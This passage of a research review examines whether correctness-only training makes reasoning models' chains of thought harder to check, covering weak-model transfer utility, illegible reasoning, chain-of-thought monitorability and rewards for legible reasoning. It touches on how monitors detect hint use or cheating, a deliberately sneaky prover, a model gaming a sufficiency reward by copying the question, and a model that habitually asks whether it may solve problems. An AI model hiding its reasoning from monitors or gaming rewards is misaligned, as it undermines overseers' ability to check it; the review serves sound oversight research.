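Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measure legibility by having weak models finish a strong model's reasoning. They take the strong model's chain of thought on a problem it solved, cut it off partway and give the first part to a weak model. Their weak models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters.

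Formally, take the correct traces of a strong model $T$, and let $q_W(x)$ be the share of them from which weak model $W$ reaches the right answer after seeing the first $x$ percent of the steps. Each share leaves out any trace with no result at $x$. The grid of values for $x$ runs from 2 to 100 percent in steps of 2. With $k$ weak models, the average success at each point is

$$\mu_T(x) = \frac{q_1(x) + \dots + q_k(x)}{k}$$

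First-order transfer utility is the average height of this curve:

$$\mathrm{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X_T|}\sum_{x\in X_T}\mu_T(x)$$

where $X_T$ contains the grid points that have values. In practice, a step is a sentence and the researchers cut the trace after every third one. They average the results where several cuts fall in the same 2 percent band, and fill the gaps between bands by interpolation. A high score means that weak models often succeed well before the end of the trace.

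Roytburg and colleagues set this against efficiency, which they measure by the length of a trace, the share of its sentences that nearly repeat earlier ones, and the number of times it changes course. A trace can be very efficient and of little use to a weak reader. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and a strong model writes two lines before answering 47:

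1. Count the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5.
2. Subtract the numbers counted twice.

Another strong model writes four lines before giving the same answer:

1. There are 33 multiples of 3.
2. There are 20 multiples of 5.
3. Six numbers are multiples of both, so they appear in both counts.
4. The two counts add up to 53.

The first trace is half as long and has no repetition or changes of approach, so it scores higher on efficiency. Suppose a weak model can add and subtract but makes mistakes when counting multiples. It fails after either line of the first trace, for a transfer score of 0. If the researchers cut the second trace after every line, the model fails after lines 1 and 2 but succeeds after lines 3 and 4, for a score of 0.5.

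Roytburg and colleagues' own example of an efficient but empty trace is "the answer is 5". First-order transfer utility would not necessarily penalize it, because a weak model could copy the 5. They have a second measure that helps with this. For each trace that weak model $W$ manages to finish correctly, they find the first point at which it gets the answer right. Let $h_W(x)$ be the share of those traces for which that point is $x$. The entropy, or spread, of these first successes is

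$$H_W = \sum_{x} h_W(x)\log\frac{1}{h_W(x)}$$

Second-order transfer utility is the average of $H_W$ over the weak models, divided by $\log 50$, the largest value $H_W$ can take on a grid of 50 points.

It is 0 if the weak model always first succeeds at the same point, as happens when every trace is a bare answer, and 1 if first successes are spread evenly along the traces. A third measure, the regression rate, is the share of cuts at which seeing more text changes the weak model's answer from right to wrong.

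Copying does not seem to explain most of the first-order scores. Roytburg and colleagues found only weak correlations, between 0.12 and 0.27 in size, between a trace's score and where the right answer first appears in it. Length matters more, since strong models that write longer traces tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). But after an adjustment for length, the ranking of models still resembled the original (a correlation of 0.73). The scores also include problems that the weak model could have solved or guessed without help. This matters little when strong models face the same problems, but it makes scores on different tests hard to compare.

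Transfer utility would be a more useful measure of the legibility tax if it predicted whether a weak reader can tell right reasoning from wrong. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by asking weak models to judge complete traces, some with natural mistakes and some with errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On competition mathematics, the strong models' transfer utility correlated with Phi-3-Mini's precision, the share of traces it flagged that were wrong. The rank correlations were 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones, but they cover only eleven strong models, and the result depended on the judge. When Llama-3.2-1B judged inserted errors, a combined score for precision and errors caught fell as transfer utility rose. On law-school logic problems, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms from Phi-3-Mini but not with more inserted errors caught. On graduate-level science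 questions, no relationship remained after adjusting for length, perhaps because a weak model can't check facts it hasn't learned.

A model can score well on language-model ratings and poorly on transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 99.7 percent for legibility and 96.7 percent for coverage in the DeepMind ratings, but ranked near the bottom of twelve models on first-order transfer utility. The two groups used different mixes of problems, which may explain part of the gap, but the difference in intended reader probably explains more. Coverage ratings allow gaps that someone with the questioner's expertise could fill, so a derivation that omits routine algebra can get a perfect score and still be too incomplete for a model with a billion parameters to follow.

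## Whether training for correct answers alone makes reasoning harder to check

In the 2024 experiment, people found a model's solutions harder to judge after training for correct answers alone. In some studies of newer models, the reasoning also became less useful to a checker as accuracy rose, but in others it improved or hardly changed. The result depends on the task, the training data, and what the researchers measured.

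Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 prover wrote a single text that served as both its working and its solution. Newer reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often a very long one, and then a separate response for the user. Training only for correct answers doesn't reward readable working, so the chain of thought can become hard to read while the response stays clear. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports this pattern in several models, whose chains of thought lapsed into nonsense before the final responses returned to "perfect coherence".

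This matters less for checking when the response contains a complete solution, because the user can check that and ignore the chain of thought. When the response contains only a number, the chain of thought is the only solution there is to check.

A chain of thought that says "I will apply each operation to the matrix in turn and read off the result" is readable, but nobody could use it to check an answer because it leaves out the steps. Completeness therefore matters at least as much as readability for the legibility tax. A proof that spells out every step can be checked, but it might not reveal how the model reached its answer, as with Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

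### Readable working

Jose tested 14 reasoning models for readability. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed meaningless phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning. Claude models were noticeably more readable. Reasoning became less readable as questions got harder, and larger models tended to be less readable than smaller ones trained in the same way.

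Jose also tested whether the illegible text helps the model answer correctly. Accuracy fell by 53 percent when the chain of thought was cut off at a threshold of legibility and the model had to answer from what was left. Jose took this as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to performance. But the cut also removes everything that came later, and a readable chain of thought might lose as much accuracy if it were cut at the same point.

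The main criticism concerns the servers that ran the models. Jose reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to competing hosting companies. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) argues that a badly configured server can make R1 produce "token soup", text that looks almost like random words. To test this, nostalgebraist reran the R1 part of the study with Jose's code but used the host Novita instead of Targon, which had handled Jose's requests. The code gives R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without the multiple-choice options. R1 answers each question three times, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores how illegible each chain of thought is.

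| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so that doesn't explain the gap.

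Targon, the host that produced the gibberish, gave worse answers than Novita, although it should have given better ones if the gibberish were an efficient private language. With about 300 answers from each host, the difference in fully correct answers is small enough to be chance, but Targon's rate of wrong answers was 11 percentage points higher, which is harder to attribute to chance. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, Targon was wrong 78 percent of the time and Novita 48 percent. That comparison slightly favors Novita because it selects questions on which Targon's runs had gone badly.

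Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Other readers had also told Jose that GPT-4o gave some bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a LessWrong post, also describes the limits of language-model judges and how hard it is to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models. Jose still thought that models get some use from illegible text, which could be true even if readable text would serve them better. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legible attempts were hardly more likely to be correct overall.

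DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable reasoning because R1-Zero, which had no such fine-tuning, was hard to read. R1 is therefore not a clean test of correctness-only training, and R1-Zero is a closer match to the correctness-trained model of 2024. R1-Zero's illegibility score in Jose's paper was 4.59, barely above the 4.30 that R1 scored when run on an apparently faulty host, so R1-Zero's score alone is weak evidence about the effect of training.

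Reasoning can also become harder to read without turning into nonsense. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 LessWrong post, looks at how DeepSeek V3.2 solves puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As a chain of thought went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces, shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and occasionally slipped into Chinese. The post concludes that the model was imitating human shorthand rather than developing a compressed private language. DeepSeek's training penalized length, but the abbreviations often saved no tokens, the words or pieces of words that models process. "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage came to 92 tokens, compared with 89 when written out in full. Some of the Chinese also contained a mistake that people make on phonetic keyboards, which is to pick the wrong one of two characters that sound the same.

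That is only partly reassuring for a checker, since other people's shorthand can be very hard to follow. It also suggests that the model may write tersely because of a length penalty, and that the reward for correct answers may have had little effect.

The strangest examples in the discussion under that post came from o3, an older OpenAI model, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One commenter, who had worked on a study of o3's reasoning, reported that the repetitive loops came almost entirely from safety training, which followed the capability training. Before the safety training, o3 looped much less but already used some words in unusual senses. If this is right, the loops aren't evidence about training for correct answers alone, but the unusual word senses may be.

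The same commenter argued that rewarding only outcomes produces such drift by default, and that developers of readable models had probably put some pressure on the chain of thought, deliberately or not. Nostalgebraist objected that nothing could then count against the theory, because illegible models would support it and legible ones could be explained by hidden countermeasures. The objection is fair, since developers rarely publish enough about their training to settle the matter. Comparing finished models from different companies is therefore a poor test of what correctness-only training does, and following one model through its training is a better one.

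### Reasoning that reveals behavior

In December 2025, OpenAI reported how monitorability changed in two of its frontier models during reinforcement learning. It measured monitorability with 13 evaluations. Some change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the model's answer changed. Others ask the monitor which method the model used, or whether it cheated. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that training at this scale does not materially reduce monitorability, but it stressed that it had only two data points and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

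According to OpenAI, training selects for chains of thought that help the model reach a rewarded answer, so the text should contain thinking that the model needs. OpenAI also says this might not last, because a limit on length encourages a model to reason less, and a model might learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in a low reward.

OpenAI's models may not have been trained only for correctness. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let the chain of thought affect the grading of some models, but judged that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found the evidence mostly reassuring in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. But if the accident affected either of the two runs, that run's reward did not depend on correctness alone.

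In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used a cleaner reward, based only on accuracy and correct formatting. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, on different kinds of problems to see whether the early improvement always appears.

Most of their tests put a hint in the question. A monitor, another Qwen model, then read the chain of thought for evidence that the hint had affected the answer. The score multiplies the share of affected answers that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of unaffected answers that it correctly clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

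$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin averages 0.25. The table shows how much the score rose during training, averaged over the two models and several subjects.

| Training data | Gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
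| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably too high. Each is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the best of several noisy measurements will usually beat the starting score even if nothing has changed. The later gains use that best score as their baseline, so they may be too low. The differences between rows are more informative, because every row has the same bias. Monitorability fell on some tests. Training on science made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

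Instruction-following problems, which set explicit constraints for the response, helped most. Xiong and colleagues trained models on these problems for 600 steps, after 600 steps of other training. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.64, compared with 0.54 without them, and the smaller model reached 0.57, compared with 0.42. Accuracy and monitorability rose together in some subjects and moved in opposite directions in others, and the pattern differed between the two models.

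Response length and problem difficulty during training also affected monitorability. When the researchers trained the smaller model on mathematics and raised the maximum response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, it became slightly more accurate, but its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that models are more monitorable when they think for longer, because OpenAI varied how much a finished model wrote, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit during training. Training on easy problems gave a score of 0.39, but training on hard ones gave 0.21, which is no better than flipping a coin, perhaps because the model solved the hard problems too rarely to learn much from them.

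Xiong and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about the gains when they examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each part of the earlier text. More monitorable versions of a model drew more on the question, but their answers tended to draw less on the reasoning. Since the hint is in the question, a model could become more likely to mention it without relying more on its own reasoning. A second test altered the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. Its results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

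Even a real gain in monitorability might not make answers easier to check, since a chain of thought can reveal that the model used a hint without showing that the answer is right.

### Reasoning that a checker can use

Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 finished models on accuracy and on transfer utility, which measures how well weak models can complete a strong model's partial reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81 percent, but ranked 11th in transfer utility. QwQ ranked high in transfer utility despite answering only 51 percent of the problems correctly. The overall correlation between the two measures was −0.39, which the researchers take as evidence that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weak ones.

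With 12 models, a correlation of that size is weak evidence. The usual test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = -0.39\sqrt{\frac{10}{1-0.39^2}} \approx -1.34$$

If accuracy and transfer utility were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would appear by chance about one time in five. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval is −0.79 to +0.24. Roytburg and colleagues report a much narrower interval, −0.42 to −0.36, but that precision would require about 3,000 independent models. Treating each model's result on each of the three datasets as a separate point gives 36 points and a chance of about one in fifty instead of one in five, but the points aren't independent because each model appears three times.

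Some accurate models also wrote reasoning that was easy to check. When small models looked for naturally occurring mistakes in complete chains of thought, they scored 0.80 on reasoning from Kimi-K2 and 0.85 on reasoning from R1, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.47 on reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B. Roytburg and colleagues link GPT-OSS-120B's condensed style to training for efficiency, so pressure for brevity might again explain the low score.

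They also tested three reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility. Training with these reward models would therefore do little to encourage or discourage reasoning that a weak reader can use.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the same model before and after correctness-only training, which avoids comparing unlike models. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded problems. They also trained two other sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Llama model.

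Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the chain of thought after each token and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ of them. CIR is the average gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

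JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, applied here to the probabilities that the model does or doesn't give that answer. If the model's answer was already fixed before it began to reason, $p_k$ hardly changes and CIR is close to 0. CIR can also be low for a good reason, since a model that solves the problem halfway through and then only checks its work adds almost nothing to its score in the second half.

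Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether the text leads to an answer on its own. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and ask GPT-4o-mini to supply one, first with the question and then without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient because the reasoning can skip steps as long as GPT-4o-mini still reaches the same answer. It can also be too strict, since people who check a solution normally have the question in front of them.

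Training reduced CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. This supports the paper's title, but it doesn't show that correctness-only training usually makes reasoning worse, because each measure rose or held steady on more than half of the tasks. SR also tended to improve most where accuracy improved most (a correlation of 0.57). Both measures rose reliably only when accuracy rose by more than 50 points, and SR fell on 63 percent of the tasks with smaller gains. Legibility suffered least on the tasks with the largest accuracy gains, which is the opposite of what we would expect if each gain in accuracy reduced legibility.

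One of the affected tasks asks the model to apply a series of operations to a small matrix. On tasks like this, accuracy can improve while the reasoning shrinks to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need written reasoning for such tasks, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this copy was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On tasks where either measure ended high, reasoning improved accuracy by about 18 points. The poor reasoning therefore appeared mainly on tasks the model could do without reasoning in writing. The user still gets an answer with no usable support, but this is a different problem from the model relying on written reasoning that has become unreadable.

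Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they took eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning by o3-mini, a stronger model told to explain its steps as if to a student, before applying the usual correctness-only training. With 64 examples, SR ended at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and CIR at about 0.4 instead of about 0.05. On the matrix task, the model wrote out each stage, such as reversing the row 8 5 5 to get 5 5 8. Accuracy on the eight tasks also rose, from about 30 percent without the examples to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets. Some of that improvement probably came from learning o3-mini's methods rather than from writing more clearly.

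The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the two measures to the reward, for instance

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of SR. With $\alpha = 1$, SR rose and accuracy stayed at about the level that correctness-only training had reached. Adding CIR instead gave similar results, and rewarding either measure generally improved the other. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the text with any paraphrase of the question removed, and they still found an improvement. The accuracy cost was therefore close to zero, but the legibility it bought was of a limited kind. The reward favored reasoning that leads clearly to an answer, and a wrong solution can do that as well as a right one.

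## What training for legibility has cost in later experiments

Since 2024, researchers have tried many ways of rewarding readable or checkable reasoning. In some experiments accuracy fell by more than ten points, and in others it rose. Few set out to measure a legibility tax, so they often compare their trained model with the one they started from. Most also report accuracy after training for correctness alone, which is enough to calculate the tax.

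### Reasoning that other models can continue

In February 2026, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, described a method called REMUL, which trains a model to write reasoning that other models can take over partway through. A "speaker" model answers a question, and the researchers cut its chain of thought after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines. Three "listener" models continue from each cut and give their own answers without seeing the speaker's. The speaker earns a point for every continuation that ends in the same answer as its own:

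$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

Here $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is the answer that listener $i$ reaches from cut $j$, so the reward runs from 0 to 9.

This formula does not include the correct answer, so a speaker that leads all three listeners to the same wrong answer gets full marks. For example, a speaker that miscalculated the gallons of paint, as the sneaky prover did in 2024, could still score 9 if every listener continued from the mistake and counted one gallon too many.

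The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-14B and a reasoning version of Phi-4, on 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, then tested them on four other sets of reasoning problems. The table gives simple averages over the four tests. A language model rated legibility, and the table shows its ratings as a percentage of the maximum.

| Training | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Phi-4 accuracy | Qwen3-14B legibility |
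|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.5% | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 54.6% | 91.1 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 49.3% | 94.7 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 50.6% | 93.2 |
| REMUL: agreement, then separate fine-tuning on answers | 53.0% | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Rewarding agreement alone lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 points for Phi-4 compared with the untrained models. Compared with correctness-only training, accuracy was 5.9 and 5.3 points lower. These larger figures overstate the accuracy lost to legibility, because they include whatever the agreement-only models would have gained from a reward for correct answers.

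Training on the sum of the two rewards left both models less accurate than before. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that the agreement part of the reward rose slowly while the correctness part stagnated, and they concluded that the two signals conflict. The weights might also explain the result, because full agreement from the listeners earned the speaker 9 points and a correct answer earned only 3. When Yu and colleagues gave their two rewards equal weight, almost no accuracy was lost.

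REMUL trains for the two goals in separate stages. It first trains the speaker for agreement by reinforcement learning, then fine-tunes it on the correct answers, scoring only the words of the final answer and not the reasoning. The resulting Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 models were 1.8 and 1.5 points more accurate than the untrained ones, but 1.0 and 1.6 points less accurate than those trained only for correctness. REMUL therefore has a small tax, although the paper presents its result as a gain. Correctness-only training added about 3 points, so REMUL lost roughly a third of that gain on Qwen3-14B and half on Phi-4.

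A one-point difference in these averages could easily be chance, because three of the four tests had between 120 and 250 questions. The fourth, ZebraLogicBench, had 3,259 logic puzzles, and REMUL scored 2.6 points below correctness-only training on it for Qwen3-14B and 1.7 points below for Phi-4, so the loss of accuracy is probably real.

Fine-tuning only the answer might teach a model to give right answers that its reasoning doesn't support. The researchers tested for something close to this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning. The mistakes affected REMUL's answers more than the original model's, which suggests that REMUL still relied on its written reasoning.

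The choice of listeners also affected the results. When trained with a single listener picked at random, Qwen3-14B did slightly worse than the untrained model on the two tests that the researchers repeated. Using three copies of the speaker as listeners gave about the same accuracy as using three different models, but led to a smaller increase in how often the model admitted that a hint had changed its answer.

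The legibility gains are small. Correctness-only training produced the lowest ratings on all four tests, which supports the claim that it makes reasoning harder to read, but REMUL scored only 3 points higher out of 100. The ratings follow Google DeepMind's scoring guide, which is better at detecting severe damage to legibility than differences of this size.

### Reasoning in a single language

A solution is no use to a checker who can't read the language it is in. Correctness-only training takes no account of language, and models trained this way may mix languages or switch to the one they reason in best. When DeepSeek trained R1, it countered this by adding a language-consistency reward, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

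$$\text{language reward} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for language consistency. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as training went on. With it, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable text. The reward measures only one part of legibility, though, since nonsense written entirely in English would receive the maximum score.

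Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, found a much larger loss of accuracy. Their M-Thinker models had to reason and answer in the language of the question, and any response that broke this rule received a reward of −1. Other responses earned credit for a correct answer, plus a bonus if their steps matched the model's own reasoning on the English version of the question. The researchers trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and tested them in ten languages.

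Removing the language penalty from the smaller model's training raised its accuracy from 39.9 to 50.5 percent, but the model then used English to answer every question in the five training languages. The larger model started at 58.6 percent and reached 65.4 percent with correctness-only training, but only 58.9 percent as M-Thinker. A second round of training brought M-Thinker to 63.7 percent. The correctness-only model had no second round, so the remaining gap of 1.8 points probably understates the tax.

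Nearly all the lost accuracy was on non-English questions that the model would otherwise have answered in English. On English questions, the 7-billion-parameter M-Thinker was only 1.3 points behind the correctness-only model after the first round. A milder reward, which gave 0.1 for keeping to the question's language and 0.9 for a correct answer, produced the same pattern within one model. With this reward, the larger model mostly answered Japanese questions in Japanese but never answered Korean questions in Korean. Its accuracy was 47.0 percent on the Japanese questions, 19 points below the correctness-only model, and 66.9 percent on the Korean ones, nearly 2 points above it.

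*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model trained on grade-school problems in Ukrainian. Training only for correctness made the model more accurate but almost eliminated Ukrainian from its reasoning. The researchers tried to prevent this by making the model's sampling less random, so that it produced fewer English solutions during training. They also separately tried training on four languages at once.

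| Training | Words in Ukrainian | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| Correct answers only | 0.3% | 70.9% | 47.6% |
| Correct answers, less random sampling | 81.2% | 65.6% | 37.4% |
| Correct answers, four languages | 79.6% | 63.5% | 33.2% |

The share of Ukrainian words was measured on the grade-school problems, where both remedies kept more than half of the improvement from correctness-only training. On the competition problems, sampling less randomly kept less than a sixth of the improvement, and the four-language model ended up less accurate than it started. The researchers also tried a reward like DeepSeek's, which preserved the Ukrainian but reduced the accuracy gain.

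A language requirement doesn't reduce accuracy if the model would have met it anyway. With training only for correctness, the same Llama model kept 94 percent of its words in Chinese when trained in Chinese and 96 percent in Japanese when trained in Japanese, and its accuracy rose by about 7 points in each language.

Other researchers have made a model reason in a given language without training it to do so. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the chain of thought with a phrase in the user's language. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, this raised the share of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning in that language from 46 to 98 percent and lowered its accuracy from 26 to 17 percent. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 70.2 to 71.7 percent. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also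 found that forcing the language this way often reduces accuracy.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, blocked all English words while the model QwQ-32B-Preview worked on problems in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on a standard mathematics test but rose on fill-in problems from China's college entrance examination. The researchers think the model tends to switch to English on those fill-in problems even though it can solve them better in Chinese.

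These experiments may overstate the tax, because a model could get better at reasoning in one language with practice. Qi and colleagues gave a smaller model a little of this practice, training it on 100 or 250 examples in each of three languages. It then reasoned in the intended language more often but still lost accuracy.

Much more practice seems to help. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with extensive extra pretraining in Japanese to reason only in Japanese. The resulting model was competitive with similar models reasoning in English on most English-language tests but weaker on Japanese ones, perhaps because most of the reasoning problems it had trained on were in English. When Jinnai tried the method on a model without the extra pretraining, only 6 of 192 chains of thought contained any Japanese after 15,000 training steps.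 The comparison models had different training histories, so these results don't measure the tax exactly.

Jinnai's model also began about 85 percent of its chains of thought with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem. The language reward did not penalize this because the question was in Japanese.

### Rewarding sound steps

Process supervision, which gives feedback on individual steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its final answer, is the best-known reason to think that legibility might improve accuracy. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one reward model on human judgments of each step and another on final answers. The step-trained model was better at picking correct solutions from a large set, and the researchers suggested that process supervision might have a negative alignment tax. But they did not use either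 reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they showed that step-by-step feedback helps with choosing a solution without testing how training on that feedback affects a model's accuracy.

Training for legibility is hard because a model can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, both for this reason and because retraining them would have taken a lot of compute.

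Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, compared two kinds of feedback on reasoning on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. In a pilot study on legal questions, correctness-only training increased the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option from 7 to 31 percent. The researchers first tried having a small language model score the reasoning, which gave an average accuracy of 57.8 percent over the two subjects, compared with 61.1 percent for correctness-only training.

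They then tried a narrower reward, in which the small model only checked whether the model chose the option its reasoning favored. Accuracy was 59.3 percent, a tax of 1.8 points. The researchers also recombined easy questions into harder ones. With these questions, accuracy was 61.1 percent without the consistency reward and 61.3 percent with it, so the tax disappeared.

The paper's headline gain of 7.5 points counts only answers that are both correct and consistent with the reasoning. Of the 2,114 legal questions, the model trained for correctness answered 1,236 correctly, but 285 of those answers contradicted its own reasoning. The model trained with the consistency reward and the recombined questions answered 1,192 correctly, and only 42 of those contradicted its reasoning. It therefore gave 44 fewer correct answers overall, but 199 more that were both correct and consistent with its reasoning.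 Someone who only needs the answer would still prefer the first model, though someone who has to check it probably wouldn't.

The clearest report of a negative tax comes from Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *StaRPO*. Their method adds two rewards based on how the model's internal representation of the text changes from step to step. One favors successive changes in a similar direction. The other, path efficiency, compares the distance between the first and last steps with the length of the route between them:

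$$\text{path efficiency} = \frac{\lVert h_K - h_1 \rVert}{\sum_{k=2}^{K} \lVert h_k - h_{k-1} \rVert}$$

where $h_k$ represents step $k$ and $K$ is the number of steps. If four steps lay at 0, 3, 1 and 4 on a line, the net distance would be 4, the route would be 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, and the path efficiency would be 0.5. Reasoning that goes round in circles scores close to 0.

StaRPO produced more accurate models than ordinary correctness-only training. Averaged over four tests, accuracy rose from 41.1 to 45.3 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 57.7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. The share of solutions without a detected logical error rose more, by 6.1 and 4.3 points respectively.

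The evidence for a negative tax is weaker than it first appears from these figures. CPPO, a more efficient form of correctness-only training, reached 44.9 and 56.8 percent, so StaRPO's lead over it was less than a percentage point on both models. Almost all of the lead on the larger model comes from solving one more problem on a test that has only 30. StaRPO still had clearly fewer logical errors than CPPO, so it seems to have improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

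One possible reason for a negative tax is that rewards for reasoning give a model something to learn from when every attempt at a problem is wrong. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on this. The researchers rewarded two models for using the right physical principle, units and reasoning as well as for correct answers. This gave the models a usable signal on 89 and 95 percent of groups of attempts, compared with the 28 and 39 percent that correctness alone would have given, but accuracy did not improve. Yu and colleagues also found that rewarding clear reasoning did not reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, because the reward carries no information about how to solve them.

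### Costly and free cases

The table compares each method with correctness-only training of the same model, in percentage points. A negative number is a tax.

| Intervention | Model | Legibility measure | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener agreement only, Sivakumaran and colleagues | Qwen3-14B; Phi-4 | Rating by a language model (Qwen3-14B only) | −5.9; −5.3 |
| Agreement and correctness in one reward, same study | Qwen3-14B; Phi-4 | Same | −4.2; −4.0 |
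| REMUL, same study | Qwen3-14B; Phi-4 | Same | −1.0; −1.6 |
| Language-consistency reward, *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Share of words in the target language | About 0 in mathematics, slightly lower in coding |
| M-Thinker, first round, Zhang and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B; 7B | Whether the whole response is in the question's language | −10.1; −6.6 |
| Less random sampling, *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Llama-3.2-3B | Share of words in Ukrainian | −5.3 on grade-school problems; −10.2 on competition problems |
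| Small model scoring the reasoning, Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Whether reasoning and answer agree | −3.3 |
| Consistency reward, same study | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | −1.8; +0.2 with recombined questions |
| Reward for sufficient reasoning, Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Whether the reasoning leads to the same answer without the question | About 0 |
| StaRPO, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B; 7B | Share of solutions with no detected logical error | +4.3; +2.6 |

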